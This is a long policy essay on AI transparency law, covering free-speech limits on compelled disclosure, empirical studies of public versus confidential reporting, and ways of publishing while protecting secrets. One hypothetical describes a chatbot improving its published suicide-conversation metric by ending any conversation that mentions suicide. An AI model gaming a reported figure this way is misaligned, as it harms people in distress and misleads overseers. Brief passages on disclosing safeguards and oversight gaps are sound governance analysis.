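Free-speech cases depend largely on what the law requires a company to say. American courts are most lenient when the government requires uncontroversial facts about a product or business that are not too burdensome to provide. For other commercial speech, the government usually has to show that the law directly serves a substantial interest. If the law compels speech that isn't commercial, such as an opinion on a political question, courts apply strict scrutiny. The law must then be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

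The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has considered several laws of this kind.

| What companies had to disclose | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Their own emissions, and those from energy they buy (SB 253) | The rule can stay in force for now |
| Emissions by their suppliers and customers (SB 253) | Probably unconstitutional |
| How climate change might harm their finances (SB 261) | Probably unconstitutional |
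| How they moderate content on social media (*X Corp. v. Bonta*) | Blocked |
| The risk that children will see harmful material on their service (*NetChoice v. Bonta*) | Blocked |

Perault summarises the last two cases. In the social-media case, companies had to report to the state's Attorney General twice a year on their policies and practices. The court found that the requirement made them express views on fiercely debated subjects and was more extensive than necessary to help consumers make informed decisions.

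The first three results come from a ruling of 9 November 2026 on California's climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished between facts about a company's past operations and predictions about an uncertain future. The court also rejected the rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions, partly because companies would have to rely on other firms' data or estimates, which might be inaccurate.

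The ruling isn't final. The judges split 2–1, and the dissenting judge thought company-wide emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. A lower court must still decide whether the emissions law can stand without the part about suppliers and customers.

The appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They hadn't published a decision by 28 November. Several outside groups have filed briefs. One, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the training summaries are commercial speech and that the lenient test should apply. Knight Institute's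 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another, which argues that developers act as gatekeepers of information that people need as consumers and citizens.

If the distinction between facts and predictions survives, the disclosures that SB 53 requires will be harder to defend in court than some that it leaves out. The law makes large developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are predictions and involve a lot of judgement. Perault argues that rules requiring companies to speculate about future safety risks would be unconstitutional for this reason. User counts and electricity use are much more like the emissions figures that the court allowed, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish them.

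Requiring companies to report to the government instead of the public helps protect trade secrets, because they remain secret if officials keep them confidential, but it may not resolve the free speech objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that the First Amendment also limits what a company must tell the government in private. If a state can't make a company publish its opinion about a risk, it may also be unable to make the company send that opinion to an official.

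### Which reasons apply to aggregate data on usage, jobs and energy?

It's hard to find a good reason to keep the total number of users secret. OpenAI announces its own weekly users, which suggests that the number is more useful as advertising than as a secret. Google has a fair point that usage is complex to measure, because someone who reads an AI summary above their search results may not think of themselves as a Gemini user. Google could solve this by publishing separate counts and explaining what each one means.

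Requiring figures on harmful uses takes more care. A law that made companies count conversations containing "misinformation" would force them to decide what is true in political arguments, much like the social-media law. California will require companion chatbot companies to report how often their chatbots referred someone to a crisis line. That requirement seems safer because the count describes what the software did.

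On jobs, a developer can count the tasks that customers give its AI, and publishing national totals by occupation wouldn't reveal any customer's plans. A legal duty to forecast how many translators will lose their work could fail in court, because it would require the company to publish a prediction rather than a count. The candour argument also has some force here, because a company that had to publish every internal study of unemployment might stop its economists from doing them. A duty to publish a few standard figures wouldn't create this incentive, because the company would have to produce them whatever they showed.

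The trade-secret argument for withholding energy figures has some weight for a single training run, but very little for a company's yearly total, which combines training, experiments and everyday use. California already requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. This should include the biggest AI developers, though company-wide figures won't show the emissions of any one model.

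The climate ruling could leave a disclosure gap for developers that rent their computers. Under the usual accounting rules, emissions from the electricity those computers use count as the cloud company's own, and only as supplier emissions for the developer. A state that wants those figures would probably do better to ask the cloud company, which has the meter readings.

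## Does publishing achieve anything that reporting to a regulator does not?

Once a state has a cloud company's meter readings, it can publish them or keep them for its own officials. Publishing them is worth the drawbacks only if it changes something that a confidential report would not. Researchers have little direct evidence on this for AI, but they have studied what happened when information about hospitals, banks, mines, factories and restaurants became public or easier to find.

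### How publication could change behaviour

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous answers to 3% of questions about drug doses. If it tells only a regulator, officials can fine it or order it to fix the model. If it publishes the figure, other people can act too. A hospital could buy a rival's model, the developer's own engineers could threaten to leave, and investors could sell their shares because they expect lawsuits. A patient who took the wrong dose could use the figure to show a court that the company knew about the problem. Journalists could ask for the new figure every few months. The company might fix the model early to avoid these consequences.

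Publishing also lets outside experts find errors and check a company's claims, as they did with Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography. Officials who had received those results in confidence could have asked the same experts only if they had known whom to ask.

Publication also lets people check on the regulator, which may have too few staff. In 2016, for example, American safety inspectors visited fewer than 1% of the country's 8 million regulated workplaces. A regulator can also become too close to the companies it supervises, which economists call capture, perhaps because its officials hope to work for them. Or it may have other aims, since a government that wants AI companies to build data centres in its country has a reason to be lenient with them.

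### When the government is the one using AI

This conflict of interest is greatest when a government uses AI itself. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) examined 135 countries in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and found that only 18% require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use, the weakest result for any policy they looked at. Of the same countries, 58% have some law or policy on AI transparency in general.

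Canada, Colombia and the Netherlands are among the exceptions. Canadian federal departments must publish information about automated systems that help make decisions about people, and the Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms. Since September 2025, Colombian public bodies have had to publish at least each system's purpose, data and developer.

Adams and colleagues also found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Reporting such a system confidentially to the government would achieve very little, because the government already knows about it.

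The 18% figure counts rules, so it doesn't show how much governments disclose. Some may publish a list without having to, and others may ignore their own rule. The data end in September 2025. Still, in most countries, a woman whose benefits stop because a computer flagged her claim has no legal guarantee that she can find out the system exists.

### Confidential ratings and public ones

The closest test of publishing information against sharing it confidentially comes from Wisconsin. In 2001, a group of employers that buy health care together rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, and had the ratings inserted into a local newspaper. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals, which were randomly assigned to receive either a confidential report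 on their own performance or no report. About nine months later, the researchers asked all three groups what they were doing to improve.

The hospitals thought heavy bleeding after birth was a major reason for poor maternity scores. Among the hospitals with poor scores, 88% of those in the public report said they were working to reduce such bleeding, compared with 27% of those with a confidential report and 9% of those with no report.

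*Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), by the same researchers, covers the hospitals' results two years after the ratings came out. Only one of the eight poor performers in the public report still had a poor maternity score, compared with two-thirds of the poor performers that had received a confidential report. Patients hadn't moved to better hospitals. The publicly rated hospitals seem to have acted mainly to protect their reputations, so publication may work even if customers don't switch.

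There are several reasons for caution. The 24 hospitals in the public group weren't chosen at random, and they may have been used to pressure from these employers. The first study included only 34 hospitals with poor maternity scores and relied on what they said about themselves. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, the public and confidential groups improved by about the same amount, unless the researchers left out one large hospital that had got worse.

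The confidential reports also went only to the hospitals, so no regulator used them to demand improvements. The study therefore shows that publicity can prompt more improvement than private feedback, but a regulator with the power to fine hospitals might have reduced the difference.

### What happened when bank regulators had to publish

Banks report to a regulator, which makes banking a better comparison for AI. American regulators generally didn't publish their enforcement orders against banks until a 1989 law required them to, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. The change was larger in counties with higher newspaper circulation, which suggests that officials work harder when people can see what they do.

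Publication also had drawbacks. The orders became more complex and contained more standard wording, perhaps because officials were writing for a wider audience. Chicago Booth reports that banks under published orders were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks under the earlier, confidential ones, as depositors withdrew their money. But the law followed a wave of failures and changed many other rules, so publication may not explain all of these differences.

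A bank can collapse because its customers fear it will, even if it could otherwise have recovered. A chatbot doesn't stop working when half its users leave, so this risk should be smaller for AI companies, though a company that depends on constant new investment could still get into financial trouble.

American bank supervisors publish some of their findings and keep others confidential. In 2009, the Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession and published the result for each one. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. But supervisors keep their ratings and most of their warnings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve disclosed this the following month.

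Despite those warnings, the bank didn't fix its problems in time. Publishing the warnings might have pushed its managers to act, or started the run on the bank earlier. The 2009 tests don't show what publishing achieves either, because the government had also promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it, which would have reassured investors anyway.

### The same complaint, in public and in private

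In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on China's 24,620 biggest industrial polluters. Sensors at these plants post hourly readings on websites that officials and the public can see, yet more than a third of the companies broke pollution limits in 2019. For eight months, whenever a plant in the experiment broke a limit, volunteers complained either privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly on the social network Weibo.

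Public complaints cut later violations by more than 60% compared with plants that received no complaint, while private complaints with essentially the same wording cut them by about 25%. The researchers also added ten likes and ten shares to some of the public posts, which would otherwise have got fewer than one. This made officials about 65% more likely to inspect the plant in person.

The regulator had the same readings throughout, so the difference must come from who could see the complaint. The published version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests that public complaints made officials care less about economic growth and more about avoiding public anger over pollution. The experiment is strong evidence that regulators don't always act on the information they have. But Chinese officials may fear public anger for different reasons from officials in Brussels or Sacramento.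 The readings were also already public, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if only the regulator had had them.

### Moving information to where people look

Two American studies also concern information that was already public but hard to notice. They compare obscure information with prominent information, so they don't directly test the effects of secrecy.

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety rules, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about its largest penalties. The threshold was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this threshold to measure the effect of publicity. Where the threshold is $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. If nearby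 workplaces improve more after a fine just above the threshold than after one just below it, the publicity is the likely cause.

Johnson found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. Johnson's 2017 draft put the number of inspections at 40 or more, so the exact number deserves less weight than the direction of the effect.

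*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) explains that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, where workers could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Some managers may also have feared inspectors more than newspapers, since a press release reminds them that OSHA is active. That would still be a benefit of publication, but it would work through the regulator.

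The other study concerns mines, whose safety records anyone has been able to look up on a government website since 2000. A 2010 law also required mine owners registered with the financial regulator to include these records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with others before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Productivity also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

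Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds, especially those that promise to invest responsibly, reduced their holdings. Congress passed the law after an explosion killed 29 miners, so public anger could have made the bigger companies more careful anyway. But Christensen and colleagues found no similar difference between the two groups after an earlier mining law that also followed fatal accidents.

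These results matter for AI because developers often publish things, such as the EU's training summaries, where few people will see them.

### When publication fails or backfires

Publishing a figure can lead companies to improve the figure instead of the thing it measures. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart-bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on elderly patients and found that some doctors and hospitals avoided very sick patients, who were more likely to die and worsen their published results. One benefit, described in NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that more of the sicker patients who had surgery went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. But overall, care cost more and sicker patients ended up in worse health, at least in the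 short run.

A chatbot company that had to publish how many of its conversations about suicide went badly could similarly improve its figure by making the chatbot end any conversation in which someone mentioned suicide. People in distress would then be cut off when they tried to talk.

Restaurant hygiene grades were long a favourite example of successful disclosure, but the evidence that they made people healthier is now weak. In 1998, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade based on their inspections. The public couldn't see the inspections before then, as Christensen and colleagues note. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. But in 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so admissions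 would have fallen anyway. They found the same drop in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner.

America's Toxics Release Inventory is another common example. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, and the economist James Hamilton found that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Buntaine and colleagues list similar programmes in Canada, China, India and Indonesia.

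Nobody can tell from the total how much of the large fall in reported releases came from publication and how much from regulators knowing more. Officials and the public got the figures at about the same time, and the government tightened other pollution laws in the same period. The factories also estimated their own releases.

### What sceptics say about disclosure

Shen and colleagues make the most relevant case against relying on disclosure. They describe three gaps between what legislators hope it will do and what it does. They write mainly about training data, but most of their points apply more widely.

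A disclosure law may require the wrong information. For example, legislators who want to protect people from biased models might make companies describe their training data. But a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training, or end up with a biased model even after training on balanced data. Readers would learn more from tests of the model itself.

Second, published information may go unchecked. When officials tested a random sample of American food products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content, though American food labels are often held up as a model for AI. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, even though it has many scientists. Most government agencies have few or no AI experts. An honest company may also be worse off than a dishonest one. A company that admits it trained on copyrighted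 books may face an expensive lawsuit, while the penalty for saying nothing under California's training-data law is at most $2,500 per violation.

Third, true information may change nothing. Readers may not understand it or have a better product to switch to, since most large models learn from much the same internet data. Companies can also comply with disclosure rules in ways that defeat their purpose. After American law required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting sesame was less risky for companies than under-reporting it. An AI developer could likewise write that its training data "may include" almost anything.

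Shen and colleagues draw on Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), which examined 18 disclosure policies. The book argues that disclosure works when people use the information to make different choices and companies then change in response. The Wisconsin hospitals are a partial exception, because they changed even though patients did not switch hospitals.

Publishing a document isn't an achievement in itself, as the sceptics say, but their examples mostly show badly designed disclosure. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend clearer goals, a standard format and proper enforcement. The sceptics' criticism also applies less to some AI impacts than to training data. A company's yearly electricity use, for example, is a single number that an auditor can compare with a bill and a reader can understand without knowing how a model works.

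### Does AI meet the conditions?

The table compares the main cases. In the third column, it matters whether the company could influence its own result.

| Case | What researchers could compare | Who measured performance | Who seems to have created the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin hospitals | Confidential and public ratings | Analysts using state data | Hospitals' concern for their reputation |
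| Bank enforcement orders | Confidential and public orders | Regulators | Newspapers and depositors |
| Heart-surgery report cards | No report cards and public ones | State programmes | Doctors' and hospitals' concern for their results |
| Restaurant grades | Unpublished and public scores | Inspectors | Diners |
| Toxic releases | Little information and public figures | The factories | Investors, at least at first |
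| Chinese polluters | Private and public complaints about public data | Sensors | Officials' fear of public anger |
| Workplace safety | Obscure and prominent records | Inspectors | Workers in areas with strong unions |
| Mine safety | Obscure and prominent records | Inspectors | Investors |

In the cases with the best evidence that publication worked, someone other than the company usually took the measurements. AI developers mostly measure their own impacts, as OpenAI did for its crisis estimates, so their figures are more like the factories' own estimates of their toxic releases. External evaluators could help, but they mostly test for severe risks and seldom study how a model affects its ordinary users.

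Hibbard and colleagues think public ratings of hospitals work when many people see them, the hospitals expect to be rated again, and readers can quickly tell which did well or badly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but it ranks companies by how much they disclose, so a company with a harmful product can score well by being open about the harm. There is no similar ranking of harm, and a parent can't compare OpenAI's crisis estimates with a rival's if the rival publishes none.

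It also matters whether the people who read the information have power over the company. Businesses that buy AI have some, particularly over security and accuracy. So do the developers' own researchers, who can easily find another job. But the people most affected by AI often have very little. The factory worker in Johnson's study could put pressure on the company that was endangering her, but a translator who loses her work to a chatbot doesn't work for the company that made it, and a union at her old agency can't bargain with that company.

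Investors may even reward a company for the harm it discloses. They sold shares in dangerous mines partly because accidents can lead to fines and closures. If a developer published figures showing that its model had replaced 50,000 translators, its share price might well rise. Publication could still help, mainly by informing voters and the officials who plan retraining, who can act without the company's cooperation.

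Publishing seems more likely to work for mental-health harms, because a company's reputation is at stake, parents can choose another chatbot, and courts can award damages. If residents near a data centre get energy figures for that site, they can put pressure on a council that has to approve its expansion. A regulator would still be useful in both cases, because someone has to make companies count the same way and check the results. Most of the successful examples above also began with information that officials had collected, so they are better evidence for publishing what regulators know than for replacing regulators with publication.

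## How can the public be informed without exposing what must stay confidential?

A regulator that wants to publish what it knows must leave out attack methods, trade secrets and private conversations. It can summarise a report, remove passages, delay publication, publish only totals, or let a few researchers see the data. Other industries have tried most of these methods, so there is some evidence on how they go wrong.

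### Summaries and redactions

To publish a summary of a confidential report, a company gives the full text to someone who must keep it secret, and one of them writes a shorter version for everyone. In May 2026, for example, the evaluator METR published a report on the risks of AI companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable ones, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

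When a public summary fails, it is usually because it leaves out bad news. If a model fails three of 12 tests and the summary mentions only the other nine, readers can't tell that anything is missing. Such omissions are most likely when the company writes its own summary, as under the EU's Code of Practice. A regulator with the full text could help by publishing a one-sentence confirmation that the summary is fair, which would reveal nothing confidential.

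Redaction removes some passages and leaves the rest as written. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish risk assessments and outside audits every year. They can remove confidential passages, but they must send regulators the complete text and their reasons for the removals. California's SB 53 requires companies to give readers the reasons, but lets them keep the complete text instead of sending it to regulators. A law could easily require companies to give the public their reasons and regulators the complete text.

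Audits under the DSA can be blunt. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub refused to check ages across its whole site, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. In its latest assessment, Google added the risk that people use AI to think about suicide. But the documents are long, legalistic and hard to understand, and they don't show whether users are safe.

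Redaction can also take so long that someone else publishes first. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. It must publish a version of the decision, but only after considering the rights of everyone named in it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that in January 2026, Republicans on a US House committee released an inconsistently redacted copy and presented it as a "secret censorship decision". Many people therefore first heard of the document from its opponents.

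### Publishing later

Security researchers have long published software flaws after a delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, tells the software's maker privately and gives it 90 days to fix the flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. In July 2025, the team began announcing, within about a week of telling the maker, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw.

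A fixed deadline for publishing the details of a flaw gives makers a reason to fix it quickly. The EU's AI Act sets no such deadline for serious incidents. The main drawback is that some users will not have installed the fix when the details come out. For a weakness in widely used cryptography, 90 days would be far too short. The delay should depend on how long repairs take, but the company responsible for the flaw shouldn't choose it.

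The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell authorities and users different things about security flaws. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, and it must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. These reporting duties took effect in September 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026). The law covers software and connected devices, so an AI model that people use only through a website may fall outside it.

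### Statistics from a public body

A public body can also collect confidential reports and publish them as data. American doctors and patients can report side effects of medicines to the Food and Drug Administration, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The agency's database held more than 27 million reports by September 2023, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which suggests a similar system for AI.

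These counts mean little without the number of users. A drug with 100 reports and 100,000 users has 20 times as many reports per user as one with 500 reports and ten million users. California's yearly incident summary and its count of crisis referrals will have the same problem.

A database can also be huge without being very informative. The Commission's public database of decisions to remove or restrict online content has more than 45 billion entries, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. But the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Ireland 2026* (2026) finds that the database is largely descriptive and can't be used to judge whether platforms moderate well. The same review reports that an independent appeals body in Dublin overturned more than 75% of the decisions it examined. This isn't the general error rate, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. To estimate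 that rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the database's entries.

### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a company directly for data that anyone can see on its website, such as public posts. For internal data, such as which posts a platform showed to whom, they have to apply to a national regulator. In both cases, they must study risks to society in the EU, be independent of commercial interests and keep the data secure.

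Even the public data have been hard to get. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Confidentiality can't have been the main reason, because X sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group free access before the Hungarian elections. The Commission accepted X's plan for wider reform in July, but Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies* that it disclosed little about how X will vet applicants.

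Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application, made the day the portal opened, to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion wasn't binding. The Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland.

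The Irish regulator refused the application after about 80 working days. It had failed five of the seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were researchers. All worked at Dutch universities, but they had sent documents in a language the regulator couldn't accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and think strict checks are right for such sensitive data. They advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

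By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received any data, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But twelve days later, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that regulators hadn't approved a single request, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Perhaps AlgorithmWatch had applied but was still waiting for the data.

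France shows that confidential access can work on a larger scale. Alliancy reports that one French committee handles nearly 750 applications a year for 579 sources of government data. Comparing this with the DSA is a little unfair, because the French state already holds these data and the DSA's system is new. But researchers in France can go to one committee for many sources, while the DSA requires a separate application for each platform.

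Article 40 will soon matter for AI. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a system related to the search function, but the Commission hasn't settled this, so it's unclear how much of ChatGPT will be open to researchers. Someone who wants to study conversations about suicide would need the chat data, and the easier route to public data would hardly help because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't public.

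Researchers also have to know what data to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller called the catalogues superficial. Researchers depend on the company they are studying to supply the data. In *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) cites studies in which official research tools omitted about half of what Instagram's Explore page showed users. She adds that even complete data show what a system did, but not how it affected people. To learn that, researchers have to ask users, who can also donate copies of their own chats.

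### Measuring use without exposing conversations

A developer can study conversations on its own servers and publish only totals that leave out very small groups, as Anthropic does. The United States went further in its 2020 census by adding small random errors to the published counts, a method called differential privacy.

A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. To protect a simple count of people, a statistician can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the typical error is about three people. An error of that size barely affects a national total of 1.2 million, but it makes a count of three people in a small town almost useless. Hiding such small counts is the method's purpose,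 because it protects the people in them, but it is also the main drawback.

Random errors don't help if the developer's software counted the wrong conversations. Social media companies deal with this by having people check a random sample of posts, including posts the software didn't flag, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same. If reviewers found 15 crisis conversations in a random sample of 10,000, the true share would probably be between 0.08% and 0.25%. To halve that range, they would have to read about four times as many private conversations. An outside auditor could at least check the reviewers' work on the company's own computers, without taking any conversations away.

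### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues apply layered disclosure to models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can also use those models. Their proposal has four categories, and they suggest a general version for the public and a fuller one for regulators and trusted evaluators.

| Category | For the public | For regulators and trusted evaluators |
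|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, and broadly how internal models differ from public ones | Detailed use of computing power, and early information on new models |
| Usage | General tasks, such as coding | Where models work in the training process, and how independently |
| Safety measures | The general approach to training and monitoring | Specific safeguards, and attempts to defeat them |
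| Governance | General rules, such as how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. If companies can't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would have them start with four items: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards exist, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that the last item may be better suited to private reports, because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

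They also raise an unusual objection to publication. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, rivals might speed up their own research. This is a real concern, and publishing a rounded figure months later would only partly address it.

The proposal is useful mainly as a list of questions for officials, because for now it lets companies decide which answers to publish. It also includes no separate version for business customers, although a bank might want to know whether a human reviewed the changes behind the model it buys. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written report can later count against them. But a company can leave out an embarrassing fact without writing anything false, as OpenAI did when it omitted the early warnings from its first account of the Hugging Face break-in.

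### A standard format

Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every developer regularly publish a transparency report in the same format. They took the idea from social media and telecoms. Google's first report, published in 2010, covered government requests for user data and content removal. By 2021, 88 companies had published a transparency report. But the companies largely chose what to count and how, so readers couldn't easily compare the reports, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures. New voluntary reporting has fallen steeply since 2021.

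The DSA's first mandatory reports show the advantage of having someone other than the company choose what it discloses. X had to report its moderators' languages, which it probably would not have done voluntarily. It had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for Polish, Dutch and Italian.

The AI reports would therefore have a fixed set of questions, the 100 indicators from the first Transparency Index. Developers would put their answers in one place, in a common structure, and explain the context of each answer and how they calculated it. If they withheld an answer, they would still include its field, preferably with a reason. Bommasani and colleagues compiled a sample report from the best existing disclosures of nine developers and could fill in 82 of the 100 fields. No developer they examined had disclosed the other 18, several of which concerned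 labour, usage and impact. They also compared the indicators with six government policies and found that 57 of the 100 appeared in none of the policies.

The idea has been only partly adopted. Fewer developers wrote their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index than for the previous one, the OECD's questionnaire is mostly about risk management, and companies do not have to publish the EU's standard form. Representative Beyer's bill would set common public requirements, but only in the United States. None of these yet requires every large developer to publish comparable figures on use, harm and energy.

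### Six facts and three audiences

The table illustrates how a large developer might combine these methods. The dates and levels of detail are judgements, and no existing law requires all of them together.

| Fact | The public | Governments | Business customers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use by sector | Twice a year: number of users and shares for broad sectors | Same dates: a finer breakdown | Same as the public | Broad totals reveal little about any person or customer |
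| Crisis conversations | Twice a year: national totals, with the method and error rate | Same dates: the checks behind the totals | Before they deploy a model: how well it responds in tests | People need comparable figures, but conversations are private |
| Energy per training run | After a year: a rounded figure | Within a month: the exact figure | Same as the public | The figure tells rivals less as the model ages |
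| A serious accident | Within days: a short notice. Within six months: a full account | Within 24 hours: the known facts, then full records | At once, if it affects their product: what to do | People need warnings before the investigation ends |
| Results of a biological-risk test | At release: the conclusion, the safeguards and who checked them | Before release: full results, for a few cleared experts | At release: the conclusion and any limits on use | The details could help someone build a weapon |
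| A security weakness | Within a week: that it exists. After repairs: the details | At once: full details, for those coordinating repairs | At once: protective steps, without the attack method | Defenders need time to act before attackers learn the method |

The energy row is the easiest to dispute. An environmental group could argue that a figure is of little use a year later, when a newer model has replaced the old one. A developer in close competition might want to wait two years before publishing it. Publishing the company's total energy use every year would meet part of the environmental group's demand without revealing much about any single run.

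Some biologists would want the biological test's method published so they could tell whether the company had set itself an easy test. Others would worry that a would-be attacker could learn which model to try from the conclusion alone. That worry is greatest for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have.

A developer with 300,000 business customers can't expect all of them to keep a security weakness secret, so anything it tells them may reach attackers within hours. It could tell hospitals and power companies first, but a small clinic would reasonably ask why it has to wait.

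When an accident is made public, the hardest choice is whether to name the company. Supporters of confidential reporting would leave the name out so that companies keep reporting near misses. I would name the company when someone outside it has suffered serious harm. The victims will often know who was responsible anyway, and other customers need to know whether they use the same model.
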